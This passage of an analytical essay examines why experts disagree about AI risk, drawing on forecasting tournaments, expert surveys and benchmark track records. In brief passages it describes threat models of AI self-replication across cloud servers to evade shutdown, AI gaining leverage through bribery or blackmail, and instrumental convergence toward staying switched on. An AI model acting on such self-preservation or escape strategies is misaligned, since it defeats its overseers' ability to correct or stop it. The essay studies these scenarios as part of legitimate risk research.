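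If evaluators find these abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more. They will disagree less only if the evaluators find nothing, because Yael will then be less worried. So the best shared crux reduces disagreement mainly by reassuring the concerned camp, and that will take until 2030.

Even the one-point reduction depends on whose probability we use. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points with Yael's 31.5%, since she can't expect to change her own mind on average, but falls to 20.9 with Blake's 15%. The expected convergence comes entirely from Blake thinking that the outcome will reassure Yael more than she expects.

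The wording leaves evaluators a lot to decide. They might accept that a model can "evade being deactivated" if it rents servers from several cloud companies, so that other copies keep running when one is shut down. Or they might require it to break into well-defended private data centres and hide there, which is far harder. The first condition requires only a good strategy for replication, while the third seems to require success in the real world. James, a sceptic, pointed out that a model could pass all three "only barely", and that the question requires neither harm to humans nor an escape that has already happened.

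These details matter to anyone judging, before 2030, whether the crux has been met. An evaluator with aims like METR's would have to conclude that leading models have all three abilities. A single incident in which an AI system copied itself or escaped a test wouldn't be enough. Two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether the crux had been met, probably along the same lines as they already do.

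Some concerned participants also thought a positive finding would be good news, because it would show that evaluators can catch dangerous abilities in time, or because it would force governments to act. Others thought it would mean there was less time left. One said both might be true and didn't know which would matter more.

Other questions were expected to push the camps further apart. The one expected to do so most was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Riley, from the concerned camp, put the risk at 30%, and would lower it to 15% if they did and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.0000001%, would keep the same estimate either way. Since both thought the researchers probably wouldn't become less worried, the most likely result was a wider gap.

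### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation, that the camps expect different things in the long run, has more support. Both camps thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned participants. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned participants' median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

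The sceptics gave several reasons for this four-century delay. A few important tasks might keep needing people for a long time, as with self-driving cars. Power over the physical world would require good robots, which they expected to lag behind. Societies might also decide not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic put the chance of this at 20.4%, and the median concerned participant put it at 4%. The concerned camp replied that AI could speed up its own development and could act without robots, through computer networks or people it had bribed or blackmailed.

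At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These were human extinction due to AI, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| When the first such outcome occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
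| Never in that period | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics saw a 30% chance of disaster within a thousand years and the concerned participants 40% (100% minus the last row). This surprisingly small gap suggests that much of the dispute is about timing.

The agreement is weaker than it looks, though. The sceptics' column adds up to about 110% because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers. If we add their first three rows instead of subtracting the fourth from 100%, the sceptics also come out at about 40%, so the ten-point gap may not exist.

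The two camps were also worried about different events. The concerned participants gave median probabilities of 12% that AI would deliberately cause human extinction before 2100 and 3% that it would do so by accident. The sceptics gave 0.02% and 0.01%. Nearly all of the sceptics' 7.6% must therefore refer to disasters that humanity survives. The sceptics were more pessimistic about people misusing AI and causing a large drop in well-being, which they put at 4%, compared with the concerned participants' 2%. Some of the apparent agreement in the totals comes from putting such different events into one category.

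A thousand-year forecast is also about as far as possible from the conditions in which Kahneman and Klein would trust intuition. The result is still useful for ruling out the idea that the sceptics think advanced AI is safe.

Participants also disagreed about what some developments would mean for AI risk. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median probability was 43% among concerned participants and 2% among sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would be a sign of neither. Some reasoned that an AI system able to transform the economy could also be dangerous, while others reasoned that if AI was making people so rich, they must have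 learned to control it. Settling how likely such growth is would not resolve the disagreement about what it would mean for risk.

### Different starting points

The fourth explanation is that the camps have different views of how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that predictions of sudden catastrophe tend to fail. The concerned participants started from what has happened when a more intelligent species arrived, such as the loss of large mammals on most continents after humans spread. Both observations are sound, but the camps disagree about which one applies to advanced AI, and no forecasting question that resolves by 2030 is likely to settle that.

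The two camps also differed over how far to trust a long theoretical argument. Both gave a solution to alignment a 5% chance, but a solution on paper would cut the concerned camp's median to 2% and leave the sceptics' median unchanged. The sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations, which is why the evaluators' findings mattered to them.

This explanation is the hardest of the four to test, because almost any disagreement that survives debate can be put down to "worldview". Rosenberg and colleagues also allow that motives unrelated to evidence may explain part of the gap. A better test would be whether the same split appears on other subjects. If the sceptics also expected slower change in medicine or energy, for example, researchers could compare the two groups' forecasting records on questions that resolve sooner.

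### Do sceptics lack relevant knowledge?

The 22 participants had far more time to study the arguments than most AI researchers ever will. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, Field (2025) asked whether ordinary AI experts know these arguments. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two thirds came from academics, 16% from industry and 9% from AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that Field also belonged to.

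Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Each then read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three texts warned about the dangers of advanced technology. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

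Many of the experts surveyed didn't know AI safety concepts such as instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" it, which is wrong by the paper's own figures.) The idea is central to the concerned camp's case, so a researcher who has never heard of it probably hasn't considered that case in full.

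Respondents who were less familiar with the research were also less worried. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

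That reading is plausible for some individuals. Someone who says we can just turn the machine off may never have heard the argument that a capable system would have reason to stop us. If so, she made her low estimate without relevant information, and we should give it less weight.

The other explanation is that worry comes first. People who find AI frightening read about AI safety and sometimes make it their career, while those who find the basic idea unconvincing don't. Familiarity would then correlate with concern even if the literature had never changed anyone's mind. Similarly, astrologers know more astrological terms than astronomers do, but that doesn't mean astronomers would believe in horoscopes if they learned the terms.

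Field's data can't separate the two readings, but they limit how much either could explain. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, which means the two answers share about 5% of their variation. Some of that may come from the handful of safety researchers, who scored high on both familiarity and worry. Recalculating the correlation without them would be an easy check.

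The randomly assigned readings are a better test, because respondents didn't choose them. If ignorance were the main obstacle, a clear explanation should have made people more worried. Opinions moved slightly in that direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence against the first interpretation, because the texts took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people continued past them, or about 22 for each text.

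The adversarial collaboration provides stronger evidence, because its sceptics could explain instrumental convergence and still put the risk near 0.1%. But the institute had picked them partly because they were still sceptical after a tournament full of such arguments, so anyone already persuaded was no longer eligible. The collaboration shows that some people understand the arguments and remain sceptical, but not how common this would be if every AI researcher read the arguments.

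Field's more concerned respondents, in turn, were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning concepts. If unfamiliarity discredits the sceptics' answers, it should also count against the concerned respondents' answers, at least on questions about how today's systems work.

Self-selection probably explains a good part of the pattern, just as it probably raised the estimates at the Harvard event. To find out how much, researchers could recruit machine-learning students who have no view on the subject and randomly assign half to a term's course on AI safety, taught by people from both camps. If the course raised their estimates and the increase lasted for a year, the first reading would look much stronger.

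## Separating disagreement about values from disagreement about facts

The sceptics and the concerned participants argued mostly about probabilities, because the organisers had given them a fixed definition of catastrophe and asked how likely it was. Many AI surveys instead use words such as "severe", "acceptable", "responsible" and "catastrophe" without defining them, so respondents have to weigh harms against each other before they answer.

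The severity scale in MIT's Delphi study involves many value judgments about how different harms compare. Its "severe" level puts a nationwide internet blackout, the extinction of a species and "apartheid-like conditions" beside up to a million deaths. The study's paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asks how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression, but any scale that includes both has to assume some answer. An expert who thinks voter suppression is much worse than the scale implies can follow either the scale or her own judgment, and her rating won't show which she followed.

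### Would they differ if they agreed on every forecast?

One test separates most value differences from factual ones: would the experts still give different answers if they agreed on every forecast?

Suppose a panel of experts all accept that delaying a new AI system by a year would cut the chance of a disaster that kills ten million people from 2% to 1%, and that 200,000 people would die because new medicines arrived later. The delay would prevent 100,000 deaths on average, so an expert who counts all deaths equally opposes it. Another supports it because she thinks it is worse for a company to cause deaths than for a disease to cause them, and more data wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

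Organisers can test whether a disagreement is about facts or values by giving everyone the same forecasts and asking what they would do. If most of the disagreement disappears, it was mainly about facts. The test isn't perfect, because someone who finds a forecast of 2% absurdly high may answer as if it were lower.

It also helps to ask about risks and policies separately. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) describes an October 2023 survey in which experts and American voters rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, then chose whether to pause, slow, maintain or accelerate AI development. This lets an analyst check whether people who rate the risks alike also want the same policy. But the impact scale ran from "negligible" to "catastrophic", so respondents made some value judgments before they reached the policy question.

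### Policy Delphi and Q methodology

Murray Turoff introduced the policy Delphi in 1970 for questions on which he thought there were no experts, only informed advocates. Like an ordinary Delphi, it uses anonymous rounds, but the organisers try to draw out the strongest opposing positions rather than consensus. Panelists rate each policy option for desirability and feasibility, and the arguments on each side for validity and importance.

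Suppose a panel of twenty splits evenly over whether governments should license the largest AI models. The organisers might get these results:

| Argument | Supporters who think it true | Opponents who think it true | Supporters who think it important | Opponents who think it important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing would stop some dangerous models | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Licensing would protect big companies from competition | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

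The two sides agree on what licensing would do but care about different effects, which suggests that they disagree about values. If their answers had differed in the "true" columns, the disagreement would have looked more factual. The organisers should still ask how large each side expects each effect to be, since opponents may rate the second argument as important because they expect more damage to competition.

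Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson proposed in 1935, groups people by how they rank statements. Participants usually sort a few dozen statements into a grid running from "most disagree" to "most agree", with a fixed number of places in each column. The analyst then measures how closely each participant's ranking matches every other participant's and uses factor analysis, a statistical method for finding clusters of correlated answers, to identify shared viewpoints.

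Here is a miniature version with five statements and three people:

| Statement | Fay | Gus | Hana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should have to prove a model is safe before release | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Delaying useful AI is as bad as releasing harmful AI | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| People alive today should come first | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| No company should gamble with everyone's future | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| Experts should set the rules, even against voters' wishes | −2 | −1 | 0 |

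Fay's and Gus's rankings correlate at 0.8. Hana's ranking correlates at −0.7 with Fay's and −0.8 with Gus's, so Fay and Gus share a viewpoint that Hana opposes. A full study would produce a typical ranking for each viewpoint and list the statements on which the groups agree and disagree.

Ranking forces people to choose between statements when they might endorse all of them if they rated each one separately. But the results depend on which statements the organisers include, and a statement such as "AI is moving too fast" would again mix people's forecasts with their values. Q studies also usually can't show how common each viewpoint is, because they involve too few people and choose them for variety.

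### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

MIT's panel rated seven groups on five-point scales for vulnerability and responsibility. AI users and "affected stakeholders" (people affected by AI decisions who don't necessarily use AI) had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Affected stakeholders' responsibility ratings were mostly 2 or 3. Developers of general-purpose AI were rated moderately to highly vulnerable. Along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, they had the highest responsibility ratings, 4 or 5 for most risks.

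Infrastructure providers, which supply computing power, cloud services or data, had a median vulnerability of only 2 for most risks. The researchers describe the providers' responsibility as comparatively low in one passage and as moderate to high across many risks in another.

The researchers consider disagreement about vulnerability largely empirical, because better evidence could show who is exposed to what. They consider disagreement about responsibility largely normative. Their example is whether infrastructure providers should be responsible for multi-agent risks, which arise when many AI systems interact. They say the answer depends on how much weight one gives to distant causes compared with immediate ones, and on where legal liability should lie, "not on further data".

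This is hard to accept in full because their own definition of responsibility combines obligation (who should act), capability (who has the skills and resources to act) and causal influence (who contributes to the harm), and the last two are mostly factual. For example, one expert rated infrastructure providers as highly responsible for multi-agent risks. The expert's reason, which a network engineer could check, was that these providers handle the network traffic between AI agents and could therefore make sure that sensitive requests carry authentication.

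The experts' comments on discrimination by AI also mix factual claims with value judgments. One argued that infrastructure providers control which models and bias checks are available and at what price. Another didn't see how anyone could hold providers responsible for anything without completely compromising privacy rights. The two may disagree about whether providers can reduce bias without inspecting customers' data, how much privacy matters, or both.

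Because the study asked for a single rating, even matching answers can hide a disagreement. Two experts might both choose "moderately responsible" when one thinks providers could easily prevent the harm but have no duty to, and the other thinks they have a duty but little ability. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't separate who could act from who should, and that their category combined suppliers of data with suppliers of computing power, whose responsibilities differ. Three separate questions about each kind of supplier would have shown how much of the disagreement was about values.

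Disagreement about vulnerability is also only partly empirical. One expert thought that attacks on AI systems would harm users, but she disagreed with the panel's high rating for users because she considered only developers and deployers to be "exposed" to the attacks. Comparing a company facing a lawsuit with a person denied a loan also involves values. The researchers' division is a reasonable guide to which kind of disagreement is likely to dominate, but it can't explain why any two particular experts differ.

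### What counts as a mind

The AI welfare question that confused MIT's panel covered the treatment of "potentially sentient AI entities", but experts couldn't rate AI systems as a vulnerable group. The researchers told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate.

Experts understood the question in different ways. Some thought about harm to AI systems. One of them was more than 99.999% sure that there was no risk, but added that if there was, people might instantly cause far more suffering than all factory farming ever has. Another also considered harm to people who wrongly believe that an AI system has feelings and make bad decisions as a result. A third expert rated only general-purpose AI developers as vulnerable, because they would be responsible for creating a conscious being.

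A 2025 survey avoided some of this confusion by defining its subject. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. They included AI systems and simulated brains, but only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The experts' median probability that digital minds are possible in principle was 90%. These were their medians for when the first one would exist:

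| By | 2025 | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 4.5% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 65% |

Caviola and Saad warn that they probably over-recruited people who consider digital minds likely or important. They cite a larger and more representative survey in which AI researchers and the American public also gave 2050 as the median year for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience. This suggests that selection may not have shifted that date much, although the two surveys' definitions differed slightly.

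Nobody can score these forecasts, although they look like ordinary ones. The end of 2025 has passed, and we still can't tell whether the event the experts gave a 4.5% chance happened. Two people could agree about everything an AI system does and still disagree about whether it feels anything, because one thinks experience depends on how a system processes information and the other thinks it requires a living body.

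Two experts can accept Caviola and Saad's definition of a digital mind and still disagree about which systems have subjective experience. It is better to treat this as a third kind of disagreement, a conceptual or philosophical one. The experts may not agree on what evidence would settle it, so it isn't empirical in the usual sense, and it isn't normative because both may think that suffering is bad wherever it occurs.

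A forecast about digital minds can conceal a philosophical disagreement. Suppose two experts agree there is an 80% chance that, by 2050, someone will build a computer system that reproduces every relevant function of a human brain. One is 75% confident that reproducing those functions is enough for subjective experience, and the other is 10% confident. If neither sees any other route to a digital mind, the first puts the chance of one by 2050 at 60% (0.8 × 0.75) and the second at 8% (0.8 × 0.1). They disagree only about philosophy, but a reader who sees only the totals may assume they disagree about technology. Organisers could ask for the two probabilities separately.

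Answers to policy questions depend on values as well as facts. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed were split on whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good, leaning slightly in favour. Their answers depended on how likely they thought such minds were to exist, what they expected a ban to do and how much they thought the minds' welfare mattered compared with people's.

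### Did the podcast debates contain moral disagreement?

Koçak, Puranam and Truong concluded in *Why They Disagree* (December 2025, revised September 2026) that disputes about AI risk are mostly not moral ones. The revised version covers 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, from April 2018 to March 2026.

Language models split each guest's argument into five kinds of premise: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. The models then looked for contradictions between the premises of optimists and pessimists, including people who had never spoken to each other. A contradiction counted as a "root" if it didn't depend on another one. This resembles asking whether experts would still differ once they agreed on the forecasts.

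| Debate | Disagreeing pairs of arguments | Causal claims | Forecasts | Current facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 7,526 | 40.1% | 25.7% | 19.0% | 11.1% |
| Jobs | 869 | 37.8% | 47.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Human relationships | 265 | 42.3% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 33.4% |

The percentages are average shares of the roots, though Koçak and colleagues describe the 33.4% as a share of all contradictions. Definitions make up most of the rest.

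In the debates on existential risk and jobs, values caused fewer contradictions than their share of the premises would predict. Values were more prominent in the debate about relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes companion chatbots, argued that such chatbots can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements, but thought real human contact was preferable. The method can therefore detect some conflicts of values. But this debate was small, so the higher share of value conflicts could be due to chance.

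The material may not have been able to show much moral disagreement about existential risk. Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible. People are more likely to differ over how much progress to give up for a lower chance of it, or who should decide. But many of the conclusions that Koçak and colleagues compared were about what will happen, and we should expect such conclusions to rest on causal claims and forecasts. In their main example, Yann LeCun says that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy says that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible.

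Koçak and colleagues' example about jobs supports this suspicion. Sam Altman thought the transition was no cause for concern, and Ray Dalio wanted governments to treat it as an emergency. These conclusions are partly about what to do, and two of the pair's four root disagreements were about values. This is only one pair, chosen as an illustration, but it shows that a debate about policy might reveal disagreements about values.

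The method also looks for contradictions, but people can hold different values without contradicting each other. Two guests may both say that curing disease is good and risking extinction is bad. Their stated premises are compatible even if one would accept a 1% risk of extinction for the cures and the other wouldn't.

Koçak and colleagues anticipate the objection that guests often leave their values unsaid. They reply that the language models filled in unstated premises, including 42.5% of all value premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 extracted arguments and found no invented content. But a model that completes an argument about extinction will probably add a premise like "human extinction is bad", which the other side also believes. That premise doesn't show how much risk the guest would accept, and the model can't question her about it.

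Their second defence is that the adversarial collaboration on existential risk reached the same conclusion, even though its participants had months to bring up their values. But that study also focused on probabilities, and its main task didn't require anyone to say what level of risk was acceptable.

Together, the two studies are good evidence that disputes about the size of the risk aren't just moral disputes presented as factual ones. They provide much less evidence about whether experts who agreed on the size of the risk would also agree on what to do about it.

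### Whose values count

Even if a panel's members had the same values, their agreement wouldn't bind anyone else. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) surveyed 51 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society. The experts rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, and on average they agreed with every one. For example, 98% agreed that companies should test models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them.

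The survey was useful evidence of professional opinion when governments had few rules for AI companies. The experts knew more than most people about what safety tests can detect and what they cost. But whether a company should adopt a practice also depends on how much delay or expense is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk, and knowledge of AI gives nobody special authority on that. The survey also didn't ask which practices the experts would give up first if they couldn't have all 50, so a Q study might have shown less agreement.

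The public often judges AI differently. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, with 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 of 71 short descriptions of what AI might do, such as "AI creates many jobs". The averages are on a scale from −100 to +100:

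| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risky | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Useful | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Positive overall | −4.0 | −19.7 |

Brauner and colleagues emphasise that experts and the public also weigh risks and benefits differently. In their statistical model, perceived benefit influences experts' overall verdict about three times as strongly as perceived risk does, and the public's about twice as strongly. This difference alone does not show that the public is gloomier because it cares more about risk.

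The model's own figures don't support that conclusion. For the public, it estimates:

overall verdict = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Putting the experts' average ratings into the public's equation gives −3.6 − 0.361 × 19.3 + 0.703 × 15.3, or about +0.2, which is slightly more positive than the experts' own verdict of −4.0. The experts give less weight to risk, but their lower baseline more than offsets this. On average, then, the public is more negative because it sees more risk and less benefit.

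Different values, and not only factual mistakes, may explain why the public disagrees with experts. "Useful" and "risky" are partly value judgments, and people who dislike a technology may rate it as riskier for that reason. Experts can correct a mistaken belief about how often an AI system misjudges legal cases, but they can't settle whether people should have to accept a machine's verdict, because that is a question of values even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than a judge.

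The make-up of a panel matters more when its answers depend on values. About 79% of MIT's experts came from Europe or North America. This imbalance needn't distort their estimates of whether a safeguard works, if they know the evidence. It is a more serious problem when they judge which companies and governments should protect the rest of the world, because many of the people affected had no say. If organisers publish a panel's forecasts separately from its recommendations, a legislator can rely on the forecasts without adopting the recommendations.

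## When experts agree and are wrong

One of the best records of how expert forecasts have turned out comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts debated for months in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these with the forecasts. Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on a test. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that AI systems later achieved.

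| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the mathematical olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups had expected slower progress, especially the superforecasters. Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. The institute points out that many questions suited these formulas because they asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or figures that change slowly.

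Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average participant and one in the top sixth. Weak evidence suggests that the medians were more accurate than assuming no change, but they weren't more accurate than the trend line. A median, like an average, can't remove an error that most of the panel shares.

The institute had also hoped to learn whose views about the distant future to trust. It found almost no correlation between short-range accuracy and estimates of any long-range risk, so the result doesn't favour either side of the debate about AI catastrophe. A link would also have been hard to detect, because the groups hardly differed in accuracy and most of the 38 questions had little to do with AI.

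Forecasters had underestimated AI before. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins, and did so again in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated.

### LEAP's early results

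LEAP, the institute's standing panel, has made similar mistakes. In late 2025 its members forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

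The evidence is too limited to say that AI made five years' progress in a few weeks. The benchmark's problems change over time, and a reader's comment on the article says that the hard set contained only 15, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four previous leaders had solved one each, and three different problems in total. The forecast also resolves on the best score on any set, so a lucky model or an easy batch of problems can permanently raise the result. Still, 14% of 15 is about two problems, and the panel expected AI to take until 2030 to solve five.

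Forecasters have erred in both directions on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), 15 people gave a median forecast of 65.7%. The result was 40.7%, well below the range they gave a 50% chance of containing it. Another survey's median was 40%, almost exactly right, according to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's capabilities.

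The LEAP panel then went wrong in the opposite direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores forecasts from several groups, including his own as a LEAP panelist, against events up to October 2026. He had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel. AI passed that a year early and reached 94% by September 2026. Some of the later rise may come from changes to the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. If all those errors had made correct answers count as wrong, no model could have scored above 58% on the old version. But AI had already beaten the panel's forecast before the update.

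Forecasters were wrong about revenue and workplace use as well as benchmarks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd chose which forecasts to score and had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so we should expect some selection bias, although he also reports his own misses.

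In April and May 2026, panelists forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. The question required an 80% success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, while superforecasters forecast 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Within three weeks, the record had risen by more than four fifths of the increase that the experts expected by the end of the year.

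The time horizon is an imprecise measure, though. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated one leading model's time horizon at 50% success to be 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Noise that large could by itself make a forecast look right or badly wrong.

The same survey repeated a question, first asked nine months earlier, about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panelists divided their probability across a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

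| | Average in mid-2025 | Average in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise, so a long run of revisions in the same direction would be a sign of bias, although a single revision is not. The AI Impacts surveys have already produced three successive estimates of when human-level AI will arrive, each earlier than the last.

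Individual experts' answers changed much more than the averages did, even as a consensus appeared to be growing. In nine months, the share who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. Over the same period, about a quarter of participants moved by more than one level, with about 15% going up and 11% going down.

### How agreement arises without knowledge

Experts may agree because they have read the same thing. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a model of when human-level AI would arrive. She used five guesses, based partly on the human brain, to estimate the computation needed to train such a system, then worked out when companies could afford that much. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the model the landmark forecast of the early 2020s and judges that most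 of its assumptions were right but its forecast was about twenty years too late.

That verdict compares an old forecast with newer opinions, because human-level AI hasn't arrived. Cotra's date could still prove closer if today's forecasters share a mistake of their own. Either way, ten people who took their dates from her model would have given only one independent forecast.

A similar dependence may be forming now. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to the Spanish-language news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers. The blogger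 Zvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that many people shortened their timelines after reading METR's report. If experts converge on earlier dates in the next survey, much of that convergence may come from one document whose evidence they couldn't check.

Selection has a similar effect. Who the organisers invite and which experts choose to reply can leave a panel full of people who already think alike.

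Deference can spread a mistake even when everyone reasons sensibly. Suppose each expert has private evidence about whether an AI system is safe, and that evidence points the right way 70% of the time. The system is dangerous, but the first two experts have misleading evidence, and both publicly call it safe. The third has evidence that it is dangerous, but she counts two opinions against her one and calls it safe too. Everyone after her does the same for the same reason. A hundred experts now agree based on two people's evidence, and the chance that the first two were both wrong was 9% (0.3 × 0.3). A survey that collects answers privately doesn't prevent this if the experts have already read each other's papers.

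Experts may also defer to a consensus they have misjudged. Caviola and Saad asked specialists in digital minds to guess their own group's median probability that such minds would exist by 2040. The average guess was 42%, but the actual median was 50.5%. The difference could be due to chance, but an expert who answered 42% to stay near her colleagues would have been 8.5 points below their median.

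Forecasters can independently make the same mistake if they compare AI with the same past cases. In the persuasion tournament, superforecasters expected spending on the largest AI training runs to grow by about 6% to 11% a year, and experts expected about 6% to 20%. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* shows that both ranges were far below Epoch AI's 34% to 91%. Teams with low forecasts argued that training costs had been stable for years, or that companies couldn't keep increasing them for long. Over eight years, spending roughly doubles if it grows by 10% a year and increases more than fortyfold if it grows by 60%.

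Todd gives a similar account of his own misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier pace, so his forecasts often fell halfway between. He also misjudged benchmark scores, which tend to follow a curve where going from 2% to 4% early on is as big a step as going from 10% to 20% later. He had expected the later step to be only two points. If every member of a panel hedges this way, or makes the same arithmetical mistake, the panel will agree on a number that is too low.

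In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that certainty is greatest just outside the group that produces the knowledge. The people who produced the accuracy figures knew how much judgment had gone into them, and opponents of the missile programme distrusted the figures. Confidence was highest among people who supported the programme and used its results but hadn't done the tests.

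METR's time-horizon chart fits this pattern. Many readers took it as proof that AI progress was accelerating, while METR's David Rein warned that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Economists and policy researchers on AI panels are often in the position of those readers.

People who follow the work closely from outside can also underestimate how fast AI is moving. METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Zvi says people inside the companies had been announcing a larger speed-up all along. They also had a commercial reason to do so, which makes it hard for outsiders to know how much weight to give their statements.

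### How many independent experts a panel is worth

All of these causes make experts' errors resemble one another, and a standard formula shows how much that matters. Suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, one expert's mistake tells us nothing about another's. If it is 1, they all make the same mistake. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many fully independent experts:

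effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each expert's error has variance σ², the average of *n* independent errors has variance σ²/*n*. A correlation of *r* between each pair of errors multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, because each error partly repeats the others. Dividing *n* by the same factor gives the effective number of independent experts.

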